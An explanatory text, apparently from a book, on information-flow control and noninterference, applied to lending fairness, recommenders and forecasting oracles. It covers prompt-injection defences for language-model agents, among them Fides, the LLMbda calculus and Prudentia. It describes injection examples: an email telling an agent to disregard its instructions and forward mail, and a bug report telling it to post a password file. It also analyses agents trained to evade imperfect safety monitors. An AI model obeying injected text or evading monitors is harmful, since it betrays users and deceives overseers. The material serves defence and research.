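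Labels can list who may read a document instead of ranking it on a single scale from low to high, as *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes. If Ann, Bob and Cat may read one document, and Bob, Cat and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cat may read a text that draws on both.

Rules about labels specify what a computer should block, but they don't define what it means for a system to have no illegal flows of information. Purdue University's lecture slides, *Non-interference and Non-deducibility*, make this criticism of the Bell–LaPadula model, an early standard for military systems. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) supplied the missing definition, called noninterference. SRI, the institute where the theory originated, describes one part of a system as noninterfering with another if nothing the first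 does can influence the outputs that the second sees afterwards.

A five-line program shows several ways a secret can leak. Suppose that `secret` is 0 or 1, and that an outsider can see `copy`, `hint` and the screen.

```
1  copy = secret
2  hint = 0
3  if secret = 1 then hint = 1
4  if secret = 1 then wait ten seconds
5  print "done"
```

Line 1 is an explicit flow, because it copies the secret into a place the outsider can see. Lines 2 and 3 produce an implicit flow, because `hint` always ends up equal to the secret even though neither line copies it. When the secret is 0, line 3 does nothing, and the outsider learns the secret from that. To catch this, a checker has to track the data that determined which branch the program took. *Stack-based access control and secure information flow* describes a method from 1977 that treats the program's position as a variable with its own label.

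If we delete the first three lines, the outsider sees only the word "done", whatever the secret is. But the word appears ten seconds later when the secret is 1. The delay is a covert channel, a route for information that the designers never meant for communication. The last two lines satisfy noninterference if the designers count only the word as output, but not if they also count when it appears.

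### Different labels for forecasts and actions

Noninterference can express the separation that the bank wants. Suppose a system receives a protected variable X and other data W, and produces a forecast F and an action A. We label X and F as protected and A as public. The forecast may then depend on X, but the action must satisfy

A(x, w) = A(x′, w) for every w and every pair of values x and x′

In the bank with two neighbourhoods, the most accurate forecasts for North are default rates of 5% for group A and 15% for group B. The bank may use these to decide how much money to hold in reserve. But suppose it also lends to anyone whose forecast is below 10%. Two applicants from North who differ only in their group get different decisions, so the system fails the test. A label checker would detect this without any information about lending, because a decision computed from a protected forecast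 gets the same label as the forecast.

The bank could try to pass by having the software produce only forecasts, while a loan officer makes the decisions. The software then takes no actions that could depend on race, but the officer reads the forecasts and turns down members of group B. The bank's decisions still depend on race, through a step the designers didn't check. The guarantee is useful only if the system they analyse includes everyone who acts on the forecasts.

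The definition also does not rule out proxies. It changes X while holding W fixed, so a bank that refuses everyone in South passes, just as it would if it had deleted the race column. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean distinguishes the flow of information from the sharing of it, and argues that a rival criterion, nondeducibility, is really about sharing. Race and address share information, but the bank's program did not move it from one to the other. To keep that information out of lending as well, the designers must label addresses as protected too, and then no loan can depend on an address.

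### Why strict noninterference forbids every useful response

If the action is the same for every value of X, it depends only on W, so the agent can do no better than if its designers had withheld X, no matter how accurate its forecast is.

If the walker deciding whether to take an umbrella now learns each morning whether it will rain, she can take it on the 60% of days that are wet and leave it at home on the others, for an average utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. Noninterference requires her to do the same thing every day, so her best option is always to take the umbrella, for a utility of 5. Any policy that beats 5 has to treat wet and dry days differently, which noninterference forbids, so she loses all 2 points of utility that the forecast would have added.

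Designers therefore need declassification, a deliberate exception that lets some protected information through. It is hard to decide which information to release. Suppose the walker's forecasts are probabilities. Leaving the umbrella at home is worth 10(1 − p) when the chance of rain is p, so she should take it whenever p is above one half. A policy that releases only the answer to "is the chance of rain above one half?" gives her all she needs to decide, and the rest of the forecast stays protected. The choice is less clear for a recommender. Its designers might release the subject a user most wants to read about while protecting the user's political views, but an interest in hunting or cycling may reveal something about those views.

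One way to limit such an exception is to count the bits it can reveal. An observer who sees an agent choose one of eight actions can learn at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits about the protected variable. Ten such choices can reveal up to 30 bits, enough to single out one person among a billion. A single choice may reveal far less, but weak clues add up over repeated choices, as they do in a browsing history.

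Leaking even a few bits can cause all the harm the designers were worried about. If there are two racial groups, an applicant's race is a single bit, and so is the decision to approve or refuse a loan. A limit of one bit per decision would therefore allow the bank to refuse every member of one group. Counting bits works better for something like a long password, because a yes-or-no answer reveals very little of it.

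### Blocking a channel and removing an incentive

Even without a response incentive, training may produce a policy that responds to X. Noninterference is a property of the system that the designers run. If they enforce it by keeping X away from the component that chooses actions, it holds for any policy that component might learn. More optimization can't get information about X through a blocked channel, but a powerful search may find a channel that the designers overlooked, such as timing.

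However, blocking this channel does not prevent instrumental control. The planner that sends every user the same inflammatory post satisfies noninterference. Conversely, a recommender with a path-specific objective has no incentive to change users' opinions, but it fails noninterference because it picks posts to suit those opinions.

Designers could also apply the definition in the other direction and require that the recommender's actions have no effect on users' opinions. This would rule out side effects as well as manipulation, but the recommender could then show almost no posts worth reading, because those tend to influence what readers think.

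### Untrusted text as the protected variable

Language-model agents have a problem with much the same structure. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. In one of the emails, an attacker tells the agent to disregard its instructions and forward the user's top email to the attacker's address. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in data the agent has to read. The agent needs the emails to write the summary, but the emails shouldn't determine what it does. Here the protected variable is the untrusted text.

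Security researchers handle this with integrity labels, which mark data as trusted or untrusted. Trusted data may flow into untrusted data, as when the agent quotes the user's request in a draft full of web material, but untrusted data may not flow into anything trusted. Costa and colleagues built a system called Fides that tracks both integrity and confidentiality.

1. Every email, file or web page gets labels for whether it is trusted and who may read it. The user's request is trusted.
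2. The language model that plans the work proposes one action at a time, such as reading a mailbox or sending a message. Its conversation carries the join of the labels of everything it has read.
3. If an action returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation's, Fides stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can tell a tool to send the contents of the variable without ever reading them.
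4. If someone has to read the contents, Fides passes them to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools. Its answer goes into a new variable.
5. Before each action, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. It allows a consequential action only if trusted data led to it, and it allows a message only if every recipient may read what the message contains.

The planning model asks the quarantined model to summarize the emails and has the summary sent to the manager. The planning model sees neither the emails nor the summary. An attacker could still trick the quarantined model into writing an empty summary, but not into choosing another recipient.

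Some tasks require the planner to use information from untrusted data. If the user says "create a calendar event if anyone has asked for a meeting", the planner's next step depends on whether anyone has. Fides can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, and the policy can then allow the planner to act on it. This is declassification measured in bits, which researchers call endorsement when it applies to integrity. A malicious email can still cause a false meeting to appear in the calendar, with details the attacker chose, but one bit is too little to carry an instruction to forward the mailbox.

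### A weaker guarantee for secrets

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes Fides as the first research to state formally what this kind of tracking guarantees for an agent. The guarantee is noninterference for untrusted data and a weaker property, explicit secrecy, for confidential data.

A run of a program passes the test for explicit secrecy if the steps it performed would have produced the same public results with different secrets. In the five-line program, line 1 fails because copying a different secret gives a different result. Line 3 passes because, if the secret was 1, the step performed was "set `hint` to 1", which has the same result whatever the secret is. Explicit secrecy ignores what an outsider can learn from which steps the program performed.

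The difference arises in step 5, where Fides checks the label of the decision to act for a consequential action and the label of the contents for an outgoing message. If an agent reads a private medical file and then looks up a clinic on a public website, the search might contain no private text, but the website's operator could still guess why the agent made it.

Costa and colleagues accept this leak because noninterference for secrets would be too restrictive. It would in effect bar an agent that had used any tool that might read a secret from using any tool with public effects. An assistant that had looked at its user's private calendar, for example, could not book a restaurant. Noninterference is less restrictive for untrusted data because the user's request often determines what the agent should do. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks for testing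 agents, the right actions depended on the content of the data in only 5% of the office tasks, but in 44% of the banking tasks.

### How well Fides works

The researchers tested Fides on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, with attacks hidden in the data. Without policy checks, an ordinary agent using GPT-4o carried out 152 of the attacks and Fides carried out 21. With the checks, neither carried out any. AgentDojo's scoring still counted three attacks on Fides as successful, which the researchers attribute to scoring errors and to actions that their policies allow.

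The zero is weaker evidence about real-world attacks than it looks. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels were bound to cover every attack. The result confirms that the software enforces its policies, but a company would have to work out which of its data an attacker could reach.

The checks also prevented the agents from finishing many legitimate tasks. The table shows the share they completed when nobody attacked them.

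| | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| Fides, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

On average, Fides's task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent's under the same checks. With o1, a stronger model at the time, the advantage grew to 16 points. Fides did worse on travel tasks because the policies allow many travel tools to run on untrusted data, so hiding that data only made the tasks harder for GPT-4o.

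Some tasks failed because the policy worked as intended. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy is designed to prevent. One task that should have failed succeeded. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent changed the password without breaking the policy because it judged the transactions by their amounts and dates, which were trusted, and never read the untrusted descriptions.

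*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) objects to comparing the first and last rows of such a table, because the protected agent has to finish without human help while the unprotected agent may do anything. Real products usually ask a person to approve consequential actions, and an agent with labels needs to ask only when it can't show that an action is safe. Even basic label checks cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

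### A noninterference theorem for agents

The proofs for Fides cover one particular planning loop. Garby and colleagues wanted a theorem for agents in general, including agents that write and run their own code. Their LLMbda calculus is a minimal programming language based on the lambda calculus, in which everything is a function. It adds labels and three operations: prompting a language model, branching off a temporary copy of the conversation, and clearing the conversation.

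By the theorem, if two programs differ only in data that an observer may not see, and both finish, then everything the observer may see is the same in both. Unlike explicit secrecy, this guarantee covers implicit flows. In one of the paper's examples, a conversational version of lines 2 and 3, a program sends the model a prompt stating that x is false. Then, only if a secret is true, it sends a prompt stating that x is true. The last prompt requests the value of x. The language's interpreter stops with an error at the second prompt, because a secret led to a change in a public conversation.

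The error itself reveals that the secret was true. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it applies only when both programs finish. It also doesn't account for timing.

Programs also need to inspect labels to enforce policies, and this can create another leak. Suppose there are three levels, low, middle and high, and a program checks whether a piece of data is at the middle level or below. If the result is public, someone at the low level can tell middle data from high data, which they shouldn't be able to do. Garby and colleagues therefore prove the theorem for programs that never test labels, use only one label above the lowest, or use only safer tests, such as one that halts the program when a label is too high.

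The paper demonstrates the approach on an agent that has to find an address in an email and send a meeting reminder to that address. An attacker has added text to the email saying that the meeting is cancelled. An ordinary agent, which reads the email in the same conversation it uses to choose actions, sends a cancellation. In the protected version, the model writes a short program before it sees the email, and the program uses a quarantined conversation to extract the address. The reminder goes out as intended. Because its subject and text carry trusted labels, the theorem implies that no change to the email could have altered them.

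The address doesn't have this protection, because it comes from the untrusted email and the example policy checks only the subject and text. An attacker could still try to have the reminder sent to someone else. The theorem guarantees only what the policy requires, so someone has to notice that the policy should also cover the address.

The proof also assumes that the model always gives the same response to the same conversation. Deployed models' responses are usually partly random, and Garby and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of the theorem to future work.

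### When labels spread to everything

Nobody can reliably trace which words in a long conversation influenced a model's answer. The safe rule is to label the answer with the join of the labels on everything the model has read, so one untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted. Garby and colleagues note that an ordinary agent could never use their protected email tool, because the check would fail every time.

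This also affects practical systems such as Fides, which Microsoft released in May 2026 as an experimental part of its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports. A malicious report contains instructions to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. If the agent reads the file, the software labels the conversation "private" and blocks the comment. Under the same rule, even an honest bug report makes the agent untrusted for the rest of its run unless someone explicitly removes the report. Microsoft is considering labels that apply to single messages or that fade as the software condenses old parts of the conversation.

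Hiding data in variables is one remedy, but it fails when the planner needs to see the data. In 2024, Siddiqui and co-authors proposed another, which finds the messages that actually influenced an answer and generates the answer again from those alone. Costa and colleagues report that the new answer is about as useful as the original and can carry a less restrictive label. However, untrusted text may affect which messages the method keeps, much as a secret can affect which branch a program takes. A later system, RTBAS, judges influence partly with a language model, which can make mistakes.

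Kolluri and colleagues instead tell the planner about the labels. Their agent, Prudentia, runs on top of Fides and knows which actions each label would block. Before it looks inside a variable, it has to explain why it needs to and list what it plans to do next. It can also ask the user to endorse the data. Suppose a harmless email lists ten jobs, each of which needs a trusted conversation. An agent that simply reads the email has to ask for approval ten times, while one that asks the user to endorse the email asks only once. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than Fides without human help and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

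Endorsement saves work but concentrates the risk in a single decision. If the user misses an instruction buried in the email, all the actions that follow go ahead unchecked. The equivalent for secrets would be a blanket permission to declassify a document. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer this because whether private information should be shared depends so much on the situation, so Prudentia prompts the user about each disclosure separately.

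### What labels cannot follow

All these systems protect data as it moves between components, but someone has to label the data correctly when it enters. According to Microsoft's documentation, Fides treats a tool's unlabelled output as untrusted but public. Forgetting to label a source of outside text is therefore safe, but forgetting to label a file of customer records may allow the agent to post it.

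Some protected variables can't be labeled on input because the model infers them from other data. A developer who wants a model to behave the same way in tests and in real use can't label the fact that a conversation is a test, because the model infers it from many details of the prompt. The bank has the same problem with race. If its network learned during training how race relates to addresses, it can infer an applicant's race from an address labeled public, and the credit score it outputs will still be labeled public.

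Costa and colleagues assume that the language model is trusted and public, so their guarantee does not cover anything the model has already learned. This matters most for designers who use one network both to forecast with X and to choose actions. They can keep every labelled copy of X from influencing the actions while the system runs, but training on X has already changed parameters that both tasks use.

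## Predictors whose forecasts change what they forecast

Researchers use the term "oracle" for a system that only answers questions about the future, with accuracy as its whole objective. Unlike the bank, the recommender and the delivery robot, an oracle doesn't have to choose actions beyond giving answers. But people read its forecasts and act on them, so a forecast can change the event it describes. The protected variable is then the event itself, and the oracle should predict it without trying to bring it about.

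Machine learning researchers call this situation performative prediction. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability of p, the probability of a run becomes

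f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last column of the table gives the average squared error of each forecast, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.188 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent, meaning that each is correct once people have read it. At least one such forecast exists whenever small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome's probability. The true probability can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so it must equal the forecast at some value from 0% to 100%.

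### Landing on a forecast and choosing one

Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks. It publishes a 50% chance of a run for each, finds that 47.6% of them suffer runs, publishes 47.6% the next time, and so on. Its forecasts will fall towards 10%. If it starts at 70%, they will rise towards 90%. The newspaper never compares a world with few bank runs to a world with many, and its final forecast depends only on its first one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an AI trained like this could be safer, because its forecasts become honest without it optimizing over which self-consistent forecast to reach.

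Honest forecasts may still do harm, as they do for the banks at 90%. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, no matter how the predictions influence them. He also shows that these predictions are often undesirable.

Now suppose that training rewards the forecaster for low error, measured after its forecast is published. Among the self-consistent forecasts, it will avoid 60%, because an event close to a coin toss is hard to predict. But its best choice is 100%, which isn't self-consistent. Although this forecast overstates the danger, it causes so many runs that little uncertainty remains. The forecaster has an instrumental control incentive on bank runs, even though it is rewarded only for accuracy. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that attempts to make the world more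 predictable can be dangerous even when they don't end in a self-consistent forecast.

A little calculus separates the two cases. If q is the chance of a run, the expected error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². When q = f(p), the error changes with the forecast at the rate

2(p − q) + (1 − 2p) · f′(p)

The first term measures how well the forecast fits the world as it is, and it is zero when p equals q. The second measures how much the forecaster gains or loses by changing the world. At a forecast of 90%, the first term is zero and the second is about −0.51, so the forecaster can reduce its error by announcing a higher number. The newspaper that keeps adjusting its forecast to past results follows only the first term.

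Demski's 2019 essay *Partial Agency* discusses systems that optimize in one direction but not another. The idea is also called myopia, or "stop-gradients" after the programming technique of treating a quantity as constant when calculating a slope. Demski's example is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player of a game can gain by changing strategy alone. A player's strategy affects the outcome directly, and also indirectly because the other players know it and can respond. Each player optimizes only the direct effect and takes the others' strategies as given. An oracle with the same kind of partial agency would adjust its forecasts to fit the world without trying to make them come true.

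Ordinary supervised learning tends to produce this behaviour because it treats training examples as independent, so the update from one example ignores any effect the prediction had on later examples. But this depends on the details of the training procedure, which a developer might change without realizing that they matter.

### How selection can reward influence

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested one such change, population-based training, which they also used in the recommender simulation. This method regularly replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner may ignore its effect on future data, but the selection step can favour learners whose past behaviour made their present task easier.

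In the first test, a learner predicted two random numbers. Each had an average of zero, so zero was the best prediction for both. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removed the randomness from the other at the next step. This raised the current squared error by at least 0.25 but made the next prediction easier.

The second test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent played against its past self. Cooperating lowered the agent's reward by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. The researchers set the agent to maximize only its current reward, so it should never have cooperated.

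Ordinary learners behaved as intended in the first test, and so did simple policy-gradient learners in the second. With population-based training and large populations, learners often sacrificed present performance to improve their future circumstances. This happened even when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues think this is because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to have a higher reward when selection takes place.

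A similar correlation caused errors in Q-learning, even with no selection and no weight on future rewards. An agent that usually repeats its actions will mostly cooperate in rounds when it is collecting the reward for cooperating earlier, so its estimates can credit the current action with a reward that the earlier one earned. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time.

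The researchers tried to prevent this with context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes its environment easier, a rival gets the benefit. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training. However, with ten learners and selection at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in the recommender simulation, where Farquhar and colleagues later reduced the drift by changing the score used for selection.

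These systems were deliberately tiny, and the policy in the second test had only one adjustable number. The tests show that selection can reveal an incentive that the learning rule had hidden, but not how often this happens in large models. Other researchers have studied whether a better way of scoring forecasts could remove the incentive.

### What scoring rules can and cannot do

A scoring rule assigns a score to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Squared error is proper when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956 and that most later work on scoring rules also relies on it.

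The incentive to exaggerate exists even when only one forecast is self-consistent. Suppose that forecast is 70%, and each 10-point increase in the announced forecast raises the true probability by 3 points. A forecaster who honestly announces 70% has an expected squared error of 0.21. Announcing 85% raises the true probability to 74.5%, which leaves the forecast off by 10.5 points but lowers the expected squared error to about 0.20.

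Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations, even when only one forecast is self-consistent. They also show that if we draw the relationship between forecasts and outcomes at random from a suitably smooth and varied class, a best-scoring forecast that gives every outcome some chance is almost never self-consistent.

With two possible outcomes and a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect them, designers can find a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. But the rule has to penalise the same mistake far more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert paid under such a rule might have millions of dollars at stake when forecasting near two thirds and a few cents near one half. An AI trained with it might forecast well only where the stakes were high. If several forecasts are self-consistent, the rule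 will also favour either the highest or the lowest, so the forecaster still has a reason to prefer one outcome. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers forecasters who predict what would happen under each of several actions, when the decision-maker can take only one. A forecaster could gain by steering the decision towards an action with predictable results. One earlier solution has the decision-maker choose at random, with some chance of taking every action, but that is hard to accept if one of the actions would be a disaster. Another is to let the forecaster choose the action and pay them according to how well it turns out, but this turns the forecaster into an agent.

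Hudson's solution is to make forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, where one can gain only what another loses. If two forecasters know the same things, an easily predictable outcome raises both their scores equally, so neither gains an advantage by causing it. But a forecaster that knows more than its rival about one action might still benefit from steering the decision towards that action.

### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

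Designers can also prevent a forecast's effects from influencing its score. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, whose answers are occasionally hidden from everyone by a random device, an event the paper calls an erasure. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer. Otherwise, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and then people read its answer.

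Let E be an erasure. The oracle's expected reward is

P(E) × (expected score of the answer, given E)

Suppose the chance of a bank run is 30% when the newspaper publishes nothing. During an erasure, nobody reads the oracle's answer p, so the chance stays at 30% and the expected squared error is (p − 0.3)² + 0.21, which is lowest when the oracle answers 30%. An answer of 100% might cause a run if people read it, but the oracle would receive no reward for that. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same thing in a diagram that includes both the actual world and one where nobody reads the answer. No path runs from the oracle's answer through the actual world to its reward, so the oracle has no instrumental control incentive in the actual world.

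Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, argues that the method also works for a simple sequence predictor, which has no reward to maximize. Like the frozen preference model for a recommender, such a predictor has to learn from data it hasn't influenced.

The main drawback is slow learning. If the device erases 1% of answers, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored examples, and people get no answer to those 1,000 questions. Erasing more answers speeds up learning but makes the oracle less useful. Holtman proposes a variant that erases answers only in the agent's planning world. This avoids hiding real answers, but the agent needs an accurate model of what would happen if nobody read them.

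The answers also describe what would happen if nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If the network predicted 6 for a company that would have earned 6, the company earned 7.8 instead. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

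A forecast that assumes nobody will read it suits warnings. Users who ask about a future danger want to know what will happen unless they act, and they hope to prove the forecast wrong. Such a forecast is less useful to a depositor who wants to know whether a bank run will really happen. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the assumption is false once someone reads the forecast.

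Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the design can also fail if, after an erasure, the users put the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle's reward then depends on a world where people read the second one's answer, so the first may predict the effects of a manipulative answer from the second. Two organizations could create this problem unintentionally by running similar oracles that erase their answers at different times. The automatic scoring system must also be safe from manipulation, and the question must have an answer the system can check. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, for instance, someone has to test the treatment even when the oracle's answer has been hidden.

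Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers. Such an answer is unlikely to contain a plan that persuades readers to release the oracle from its restrictions. But limiting the number of bits doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. If the newspaper's AI may say only 0% or 100%, it scores better by saying 100%. Similarly, limiting the number of declassified bits doesn't prevent discrimination in lending.

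Heitzig would let people read the answer but leave the oracle no choice about what to report. The oracle gives a set of probabilities, rather than a single number, that remains correct even if readers narrow it down and act on part of it. A fixed mathematical rule selects the smallest such set. If the answer has to be an interval and reactions are reasonably well behaved, the interval runs from the probability with no information to the self-consistent forecast that repeated adjustment would reach from there. For the bank, that is 10% to 30%. Another version of the rule includes every self-consistent forecast and gives 10% to 90%. The wider interval avoids favouring one outcome but tells depositors much less.

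### The case for a predictor with no goals

Bengio and co-authors offer a broader plan for an AI that predicts without wanting anything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two main parts, one that generates theories to explain data and one that uses them to calculate the probability of an answer to any question. The paper identifies three components of agency: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goal-directedness. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the aim as pursuing intelligence while limiting the other two.

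The strongest argument for the design is that accuracy doesn't require a preference about how the future turns out. Probability theory determines one correct answer to each question, given starting beliefs and a fixed body of data. The predictor can calculate that a forecast would cause a bank run without having any reason to issue that forecast. A more powerful learner should come closer to the correct answer, so greater optimization pressure should help keep prediction and goals apart in this design, unlike in many others.

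*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into requirements for training. The training process must not reward, rank or select predictors because of what happens when people use their answers. Developers therefore may not use reinforcement learning on the results of forecasts, or save several versions of a predictor and keep the one with the lowest error after deployment. The second ban would rule out the kind of selection that caused trouble in the 2020 experiments. Developers may record the results of past forecasts as data for a later training run, but each run must use a fixed data set.

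Forecasts can still influence events, so the design treats publishing one as an intervention. The predictor answers questions such as "If we publish 10%, what is the chance of a run?" Separate software, called a scaffold, decides what to publish. In the bank example, it would find that 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, and might publish 10% because that causes the least harm. The scaffold is then deliberately choosing between outcomes, but it does so by written rules that people can inspect. Heitzig suggests one such rule, which is to choose the smallest self-consistent set.

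A guardrail also uses the predictor to estimate the harm that an answer could cause, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high. To get a dangerous plan past it, a predictor would usually have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few of the predictors at any given level of training error would do this, and that training has no reason to seek them out. Their theorem is

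P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of error before training has selected among them, and C limits how much training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. But those numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either quantity for a real system. The theorem combines two assumptions into a guarantee, and most of the argument concerns whether the assumptions are reasonable.

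The guarantee also measures danger by the probabilities that follow from the predictor's data and initial beliefs. If the data don't reveal a hazard, an honest predictor may miss it. LawZero, the organization developing the Scientist AI, says that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or larger agents built around the predictor.

### Goals from the people it predicts

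A predictor trained on human writing learns about people who have goals, and some of those goals may appear in its output. A language model asked to continue a story told by a swindler should produce what a swindler might write. It can do this without any goal of its own, but the text may still deceive a reader. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that models trained to imitate people may also imitate their efforts to protect themselves or gain power.

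The Scientist AI is supposed to avoid this by separating claims from facts. If a website states that the Earth is flat, the training data record only that the website made this claim. The predictor has to estimate separately, from all the evidence, the probability that the Earth is flat. A user can then ask what is true instead of what somebody would say.

This works only if the predictor learns the difference between what people say and what is true. Outside mathematics and formal science, most data are people's statements, and the facts behind them are seldom recorded directly. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn about those facts because one fact can explain many people's statements, including statements in different languages, but they present this as an assumption to test. If the assumption is wrong, the predictor might answer a question about the truth with what people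 usually say. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a network might contain knowledge it can't express in the statements it uses to explain its answers, which would make some hidden errors difficult to find.

Even if the predictor does learn the difference, some accurate predictions reflect someone else's aims. For example, if a user asks what a skilled propagandist would write to win an election, a correct answer would be effective propaganda.

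### Turning forecasts into actions

Users can also supply the goal. A simple program could repeatedly ask a predictor what an agent would do to achieve some aim, carry out the answer, and report the result in its next question. The 2025 proposal acknowledges that this would turn the Scientist AI into part of an agent, perhaps unintentionally. It suggests using the Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks questions and answers with too high a risk of harm.

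The guardrail can block only the harms that someone has asked it to check for. Suppose the recommender's owner asks an honest predictor how many clicks each plan from the two-day example will earn. The predictor correctly forecasts more clicks for the plan that starts with the inflammatory post, so the owner chooses that plan, and some users' opinions harden. A guardrail that checks for violence or fraud would probably allow both plans.

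The predictor in this case has no incentive to change anyone's opinions, but the system that includes its owner has one. The owner could remove that incentive by asking the predictor for path-specific scores, which leave out clicks gained by changing people's opinions.

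## How training can undo the separation

Path-specific scores work as intended if the owner uses them only to look up the best plan. More often, developers use scores to train a neural network, whose behaviour then depends on how training changes it. The trained network need not keep the forecast and the decision separate, even if a causal influence diagram shows them as separate nodes with no arrow from the protected variable to the decision.

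### Shared parameters

Suppose a bank's network combines an applicant's income w and group x into one activation,

h = w + bx

where x is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. The network uses h as its forecast of how much the applicant can repay, and a separate output multiplies h by 3 to get a loan score. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 12. At first b is 0, so everyone with an income of 5 scores 15 and gets a loan.

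The bank then trains only the forecast, using data in which members of group B repay less than members of group A with the same income, and b falls to −2. This makes the forecast more accurate, but a member of group B with an income of 5 now has a loan score of 3 × (5 − 2) = 9, so the bank refuses the loan. Nobody trained the loan score to use group membership, and its own weight is still 3. The score changed because it shares b with the forecast.

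Training the network on loan decisions can also distort its forecasts. If the bank rewards the network for approving more loans, training can raise group B's loan scores by raising b, which makes the forecasts for group B too optimistic.

Two networks with no shared parameters would avoid both effects, but each would have to learn about income separately. This is rarely an option with language models, because the same parameters produce the forecasts, the written reasoning and the actions.

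### Whatever earns the reward

Training favours any behaviour that scores well, whether or not the designers intended it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns a reward for completing its mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose that keeping the rule earns 6 points on average, breaking it earns 10, and the penalty is 20. If the monitor catches a share q of violations, breaking the rule pays when

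10 − 20q > 6

which means when q is below 0.2. A monitor that catches 30% of violations therefore makes the rule worth keeping. But if more training improves the agent's ability to avoid detection, and the share falls to 10%, breaking the rule is worth 8 points. In a case like this, more training makes the agent less safe. Baum adds that training the agent separately to respect safety rules may not help, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to respect the rules in only one of them.

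The reward can also depend on the protected variable through a path missing from the diagram. Suppose a platform trains 20 versions of its recommender with a path-specific objective, tests them on real users, and releases the one that gets the most clicks. If half the variation in clicks between versions comes from how well each suits its users, and half from how much it happens to change their opinions, the released version will on average change opinions by about 1.3 standard deviations more than a typical version. Choosing by clicks favours versions that change opinions, even though the training objective gave none of them an incentive to do so.

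### A penalty that reached the reasoning

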